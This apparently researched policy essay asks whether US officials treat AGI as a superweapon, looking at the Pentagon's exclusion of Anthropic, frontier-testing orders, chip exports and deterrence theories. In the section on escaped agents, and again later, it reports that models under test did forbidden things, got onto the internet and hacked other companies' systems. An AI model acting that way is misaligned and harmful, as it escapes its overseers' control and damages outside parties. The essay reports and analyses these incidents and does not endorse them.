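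The appeals court ruling may matter more than the dispute itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned that the government could now use a law traditionally associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose terms conflict with its needs. Hegseth's successors could exclude any AI company that limits military use, without buying it, suing it or asking Congress for money. If the ruling survives, officials who later adopt the superweapon view would already have a strong means of pressure.

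#### Mythos, the exception

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Amodei discussed collaboration at the White House on 17 April, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use the model. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

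On 1 December Anthropic opened a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants fixed, so the number is weak evidence of improved security.

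Mythos is the dispute's best evidence for the superweapon view, because officials put access to a powerful capability ahead of their quarrel with its maker. Yet they got that access by agreement, Anthropic kept ownership, and most of the disclosed work was defensive. The request also supports Lin's view that the Pentagon's stated fear was not genuine, since officials who thought Anthropic might sabotage its models would hardly have asked for the one best suited to attacking computer networks.

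### Testing frontier models before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. According to DeCesare's *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (2026), the order gave federal officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had the same deadline to create a voluntary framework through which developers could have the government examine a model's cybersecurity risks before release. The order also gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

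The classified benchmarks in Trump's order are new. Officials can set a level of cyber ability above which they treat a model differently, and keep that level secret from rivals and perhaps from the public. Biden's NSM-25 defined a frontier model without a fixed threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast, the NSA runs the testing instead of the civilian office that Biden chose.

Someone who sees AGI as a superweapon would want much of this. Intelligence agencies would learn what a new model can do before it went on sale, and would have time to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. They might also use some of those weaknesses against other countries before repairing them, though the published summaries describe no such plan.

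But Trump refused to require licenses or government approval, so a developer that dislikes its test results can still release its model. Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance welcomed the voluntary approach. As with Biden's voluntary tests, the government's lack of power to delay a release counts against the superweapon view. The order fits better with the aim of protecting an industry and its customers from hackers.

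How voluntary the tests are depends partly on the Anthropic dispute. Companies that sell to the government saw Trump cut off Anthropic, a competitor, across the whole executive branch. Three days after the order, he signed NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to drop vendors that repeatedly resist its policies. The memorandum does not make refusing a test a ground for losing contracts, but a cautious company might not want to take the risk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, described the government as one of the largest customers of a technology that it cannot replicate or easily give up.

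OpenAI has asked for more regulation than Trump's order contains. It backed federal testing, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October it told California's governor that it would support requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. This shows that the federal government did not face an industry united against mandatory controls. It does not prove that OpenAI expects a catastrophe, because a company might prefer clear rules that also bind its competitors.

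### Escaped agents, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

*Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) says that since July 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, and that some got onto the internet and into outside websites. These incidents are a better reason for government control than Anthropic's contract terms were. If a company cannot contain an AI agent during a test, its promises about how the agent will behave elsewhere are less credible.

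The White House still relied on promises from the companies. On 29 September Trump announced that the heads of leading AI companies had signed an accord to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatories. Four days before the announcement, the appeals court had upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

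These are the tools of corporate governance. American law has required similar arrangements for listed companies' accounts since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, except that executives who falsify accounts can go to prison. On the superweapon reading, Trump wanted the companies' cooperation first and could turn the promises into duties later. On the simpler industrial reading, he wanted public confidence in AI without rules that might slow the companies down, and the terms he chose suit that aim.

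On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. In Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), a republished Associated Press report, the other members include:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic
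- Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office

The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead in super intelligence, and to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

Putting Clayton, the country's senior intelligence official, in charge is the best argument for the superweapon reading. He oversees the agencies that would detect a foreign AI program, and can see secrets that a commerce secretary normally would not. But he is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows auditors and board committees well. The announced members do not include the energy secretary, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission. Trump announced no powers for Clayton comparable to those of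 General Leslie Groves, who commanded factories, laboratories and a budget when he ran the Manhattan Project.

The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. A proposal for mandatory testing, vetted staff at AI companies or a government computing site would support the superweapon view, while advice on public opinion, skills and adoption would weaken it.

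The companies still decide how quickly to work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would give each new model six extra weeks of safety work before the next stage of training. The policy runs until January, when the company will review it. Amodei estimated Anthropic's lead over the large Chinese developers at six to 12 months. If the extra work delayed a model by six weeks, it would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead. People who hold the superweapon view would consider that a national decision, but Amodei could make it himself.

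### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his past ties to Chinese companies. Within about two weeks Tan had met Trump, kept his job and agreed to sell the government 9.9 percent of Intel. The government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. It would pay with money already committed to Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that the company had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion for a program to make chips securely for the military.

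Intel is the only American-owned company that both designs and manufactures the most advanced kinds of processor. If China blockaded Taiwan, the United States would need Intel's factories. The government's agreement with Intel includes a warrant to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, as a government preparing for a long technological conflict would want.

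The other terms of the government's stake in Intel give it little control. It has no board seat or special information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It cannot order Intel to make AI chips or supply them to a particular company. Trump boasted that he had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion and said he wanted more deals like it. His remarks could reflect an investor's outlook or a belief that taxpayers should get something back for subsidies. The stake makes the government a part owner of a supplier to the AI industry but gives it no claim on any AI model.

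### Federal land and faster permits

Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments in January 2025 to find federal sites that private companies could lease for AI data centers, with conditions that included new clean power. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", which directs agencies to offer federal land. It is also meant to speed up environmental reviews for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, or that commit at least $500 million. The next day the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

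In 1942 the Army took land at Oak Ridge from families, some of whom had only weeks to leave, to build government uranium plants for the Manhattan Project. Today the government offers land there to companies, which would pay for the data centers, own them and decide which customers to serve. The sites have guards, fences and power lines, so they would suit a secure national program if a president later wanted one, but the published terms do not reserve the computers for such a program.

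Officials who see AGI as a superweapon would want faster construction because a year's delay could be fatal, and officials who want an industry to grow would want it too. Permits are therefore weak evidence of what officials believe, much weaker than who owns the finished building.

### Selling AI chips to China

Export policy separates the two views better than any other action here, because it makes no sense to sell a rival the means to build a decisive weapon. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China within American export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export it, which stopped sales. Trump reversed this in July, and in August he agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. AMD, another American chipmaker, accepted the same terms for one of its chips.

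Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. This is an argument about market share and standards. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, which would leave Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, with fewer customers.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has roughly six times the computing power of the H20, but Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. On the same day the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and a federal prosecutor said that whoever controlled such chips would control AI.

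The Commerce Department set the conditions in January 2026:

- It reviews applications one by one instead of presuming that it will refuse them.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.
- Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, and buyers must show that they will not use the chips for military purposes.

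The testing rule also helped the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on their entry.

Shipments were small at first. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, out of $57 billion in total revenue. At 15 percent, the US government's share would have been at most $7.5 million. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and questioned its security.

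The low early sales are therefore weak evidence of American caution, since Chinese officials caused much of the shortfall. The licences are better evidence of what Washington was willing to do. Its limit of half of American volume would allow hundreds of thousands of H200s if demand were high. Companies had trained leading models on chips of that generation only a year or two earlier.

If AGI is a superweapon, the best defense of the sales is that the United States keeps its newest chips at home, and that Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia will invest less in Huawei. Temporarily supplying second-best chips might then delay China in making its own. That could be a sensible plan for a contest lasting ten or 15 years, but it fits badly with Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which a lead of a few months could be decisive, because a Chinese lab could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.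 Trump's insistence on a share of the revenue also suggests a commercial motive. A quarter of the price would help the budget a little, but it would not make the chips any less useful to a Chinese lab.

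## Why words and spending might differ

Officials could expect frontier AI to produce a superweapon even though reported public spending on it is low. They might leave the funding to private investors, hide the government's spending, prefer to wait, fail to persuade Congress, or think a crash program too dangerous to start.

Writers disagree about whether American conduct as a whole amounts to a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they take the repeated loosening of chip export rules, including the H200 sales, as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, calls the government under both Biden and Trump the "chief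 enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as racing. The institute cites investment, executive authority and a failure to regulate, but a government might support any industry it wanted to promote in these ways. Rendall and colleagues apply a stricter standard, closer to what the superweapon view would require.

### Officials may not expect a superweapon

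If this is the reason, we would expect some officials to have said so, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, came close. In August 2025 he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He was criticizing the idea of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He argued that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specializing in areas such as coding or mathematics. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on a take-off, so Sacks was rejecting a premise of the superweapon view.

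Sacks' evidence was weaker than his tone, because Aschenbrenner did not expect the take-off to have begun by 2025 and so would also have expected several similar models that year. Sacks also acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was warning that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, according to LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*.

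Trump's statements are harder to classify. When he announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, he again compared super intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, this time as something that "many say" (Townhall, 2026). Both spread through whole economies, as the general-purpose view expects AI to do. But Britain also gained great military power by industrializing first, so the comparison does not rule out a military advantage.

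Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. When a reporter asked whether he worried that AI could lead to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any". Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI* quotes that reply and his remark that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. Trump dismissed the fear of losing control of AI, but not the separate fear of a rival's AI. Aschenbrenner could agree with Trump's September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

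The best reason to doubt that disbelief explains the low spending is that at least one senior adviser expected something like AGI within years and still helped produce a modest program. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. In March 2025, after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that Biden's team had been laying a foundation for a technology that would arrive after they left, and that the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of security and prosperity. Yet Biden's memorandum left companies to build frontier models and made testing voluntary.

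Buchanan described a technology that would change the economy and national security, which is broader than a decisive weapon. Klein's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", made one former adviser's expectation sound like an official finding. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein was far too certain AGI was imminent, although he agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came. People who share Buchanan's expectation disagree about what a government should do, as the title of the Understanding AI article suggests, so an official could take AGI seriously and still have no particular program to request money for.

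### Private money may already be paying for the effort

A government that counted on investors to fund AGI would help them build it, buy the results, and save its own money for things investors do not supply, such as state secrecy and control over the finished system.

One possible explanation is that companies are already paying for the expensive part of AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, wrote that corporations were financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. Since then, capital spending by the four largest investors, measured as a share of the economy, has passed five times the Manhattan Project's peak. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states could reassure rivals about powerful AI, concludes that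 American companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop such AI, and that the government could buy highly strategic capabilities from them while they stay independent.

Trump's promises to the industry fit this division of labor. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* quotes Trump's September 2026 pledge to "cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows". Sacks also thought that having five American companies compete on frontier models helped the country win.

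But the government has spent little on the secrecy and control that private investors don't fund. Trump may believe he doesn't need to buy control. In the September post with his slogan about winning, he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and his treatment of Anthropic shows that he is willing to use pressure. In June 2026 he was also considering public stakes in AI companies. Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser by then, warned against nationalization and called a similar proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders a "stupidity tax", according to Fortune. Trump's interest in stakes does not show whether he wanted state control of a strategic technology or just a share of the profits.

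This explanation probably accounts for the lack of a large federal program to train models. It explains the voluntary security measures much less well, because no investor will pay to protect a national secret that the government has not asked the company to keep.

### The real effort may be secret

The government could keep a budget secret, but a very large project would leave physical traces. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined the USCC's proposal as a compound in the American desert and thought satellites would easily spot it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) expected any superintelligence project to need enormous data centers visible to other countries, making it extremely hard to keep secret.

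Some experts at the research organization RAND were less sure that states can watch each other's AI work. In Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025), they pointed out that cloud computing makes a single central site unlikely, and that states struggled to track their rivals' progress even on nuclear weapons. A secret program could in theory run inside ordinary commercial data centers, where it would be harder to see from space, but many company engineers would have to keep the secret.

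The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that it has no secret frontier model. If it had one, it probably would not have relied on Claude alone for classified work, then spent more than six months moving that work to competitors. Ordinary military users might not have known about such a model, just as most of the Army did not know about the atomic bomb in 1944. But that secrecy is more plausible for a model still in preparation than for one ready for use.

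Small secret efforts are much more plausible. The government could be spying on foreign laboratories, planning how to take over a company in an emergency, or preparing cyberattacks on rival data centers. These would cost a tiny fraction of a Manhattan Project, and an official who sees AGI as a superweapon would want all of them. The public record can't show whether any of these efforts exist.

### The government may be waiting for a clearer sign

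If officials were waiting to act, they would watch for warnings, prepare options and ideally decide in advance what would make them act. Some of this is happening. Congress ordered a Pentagon committee to study AGI, and Trump ordered a roadmap for secure computing sites. According to Townhall, the Super Intelligence Force is to review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures. Officials therefore seem unsure that they would hear of a warning in time.

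After the force's first meeting, its chairman, Jay Clayton, described several new projects to CNBC. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will study AI risks with experts including Nobel laureates. Other committees will deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Sacks, who dismissed a rapid take-off in 2025, leads the council and will oversee research that could contradict him. That may bias the study, although he said the situation could change.

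No official has published a trigger for a larger program, and events that might have triggered one have not led to mandatory measures. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns and settled for a voluntary accord. Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A secret trigger could exist, since Trump's testing order allows classified benchmarks, but the order uses those benchmarks to decide which models to test.

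Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much notice the government would get. A study group is a reasonable start if dangerous abilities develop over several years, but if a lead of a few months could be decisive, a 120-day review uses up much of the available time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same complaint about safety rules, telling Fox News that the worst time to react to an exponential threat is "when it's too late". Waiting is therefore more consistent with believing that a superweapon is possible but unlikely, or distant, than with expecting one soon.

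Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers, who have no experience of it, will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency could make preventive war less likely, because leaders won't attack a rival to stop something they don't believe in. It could also lead states to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes human control.

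### Officials and Congress may disagree

A divided government could produce strong speeches and small budgets without anyone being insincere. The president would ask for large sums, Congress would refuse, and agencies would pursue conflicting policies.

Congress refused the $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress" and had given demonstrations and technical help to committees in both chambers. But that refusal doesn't explain why the request itself was so small.

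The president's advisers also differ. Sacks thought the frontier models were converging, while Clayton, who succeeded him as AI czar, argued in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton said coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries. Michael Kuiken of the USCC made a similar argument for a Manhattan Project.

A few days earlier Clayton had told CNBC that superintelligence was "a national security issue" and compared it with aviation. He said the country had promoted aviation and its safety at the same time and would do the same with AI. Aircraft completely changed warfare, but the United States did not gain lasting dominance by flying the first one. After the force's first meeting, he named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as countries with significant technical abilities in AI that America must stay ahead of.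 Iran seems unlikely to build the first superintelligence, so he may have been thinking mostly of cyberattacks. His remarks are at least as consistent with wanting a general technological lead as with racing to build one decisive system.

Katzke and Futerman drew this distinction before Trump took office. They thought the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general advantage over China. They also thought the call for a Manhattan Project had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Policy over the next two years mostly fit their assessment.

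Disagreement is a weaker explanation where presidents can act without Congress. Trump loosened the chip rules himself, and neither he nor Biden publicly ordered a DX rating for AI. If infighting were the only cause, two such different administrations would probably have produced more varied results.

### Manhattan Project language may be a way to win money and attention

People tend to use a comparison as a sales pitch when they want something, whatever they think of the technology. In March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor. The Genesis Mission began eight months later.

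Around the same time, OpenAI told the Trump administration that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted material. The company wanted a favorable reading of copyright law and presented this as a matter of national survival against China. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, which would also have slowed its Chinese competitors.

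Sacks is the clearest example of someone who talks about an AI race without holding the superweapon view. Five months after he dismissed the idea of a rapid take-off, he attacked people who wanted stronger safety measures, warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). He saw the race as a contest for markets and technical leadership, and believed regulation could make America lose it.

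Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. But they allow that some of these people probably believe it, and people with something to gain can still be right. Kuiken also had no obvious commercial reason to propose a Manhattan Project.

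The language has worked badly as a way to win budgets, even for Genesis. When Gil asked for more money in November 2026, he talked about the scale "warranted for the American economy" and did not mention a weapon. An official who thought fear would persuade Congress would probably have used it then.

The language seems more useful for resisting limits on the industry. Clayton's warning about not being first supports his refusal to pause development. In a September 2026 post, Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, at a time when many communities opposed new data centers, and warned critics and leakers. Both men were arguing that the United States should not slow its companies down, which costs the Treasury almost nothing, and neither was asking for public money.

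### Believing in the danger and still refusing a crash program

The inference from low spending is also weak because some people who expect a decisive weapon oppose a crash program for that very reason. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence and give one state a "strategic monopoly", but they reject the USCC's proposal. They argue that if the United States tried to win such a monopoly, China would act before the United States succeeded.

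They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that fears a rival's project can respond in steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Agents or hackers quietly spoil the training, for example by altering data or a model's weights.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centers.
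5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Burying the data centers would not solve the problem, in their view. Construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. A government that accepted this argument would spend little on a national AI project and more on spying, cyber weapons and chip controls, much of it in secret.

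The RAND experts mainly object that the theory rests on optimistic assumptions. It requires rivals to be able to see and disable each other's progress, and neither is certain when the computing is spread over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably only delay progress. They argue that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. In their paper with Rendall, they doubt that a nuclear-armed state would go to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, although it might if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

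Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want to race, who hold the superweapon view and assume that states understand what is at stake. The decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and come suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would then have good reason to attack before the project finished, and that the risk of losing control would be greatest because progress was so fast. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to threaten democracy at home.

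They describe the choice as a trust dilemma. Each state prefers that neither side races, but will race if it expects the other to. The table adapts their illustrative payoffs, in which higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

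Suppose the United States thinks the probability that China will hold back is *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. The payoffs are invented, so the 11 percent is not an estimate, but the example shows why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

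In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, and would race whatever it expected the other to do. An official who sees no danger of losing control, and little danger of war, may believe this is the real situation. The main objection to Rendall and colleagues' argument is that it depends on leaders being rational, well informed and frightened of the same things. It also depends on inspections that work, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with far less to see.

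Neither theory matches what American officials say. Trump has dismissed the danger of losing control, Clayton has rejected a pause, and neither has given fear of Chinese sabotage as a reason to avoid a national program. The government's conduct also does not fit the alternatives these writers propose. Hendrycks and colleagues would track advanced chips as closely as enriched uranium. They criticized a "hands-off" strategy in which companies face no mandatory tests, sell chips to any buyer and release their models openly. Trump has kept the newest chips from China, but he has allowed H200 sales, encouraged open models and made testing voluntary. If he were avoiding a crash program because he feared a superweapon, he would have had reason to be stricter on all three.
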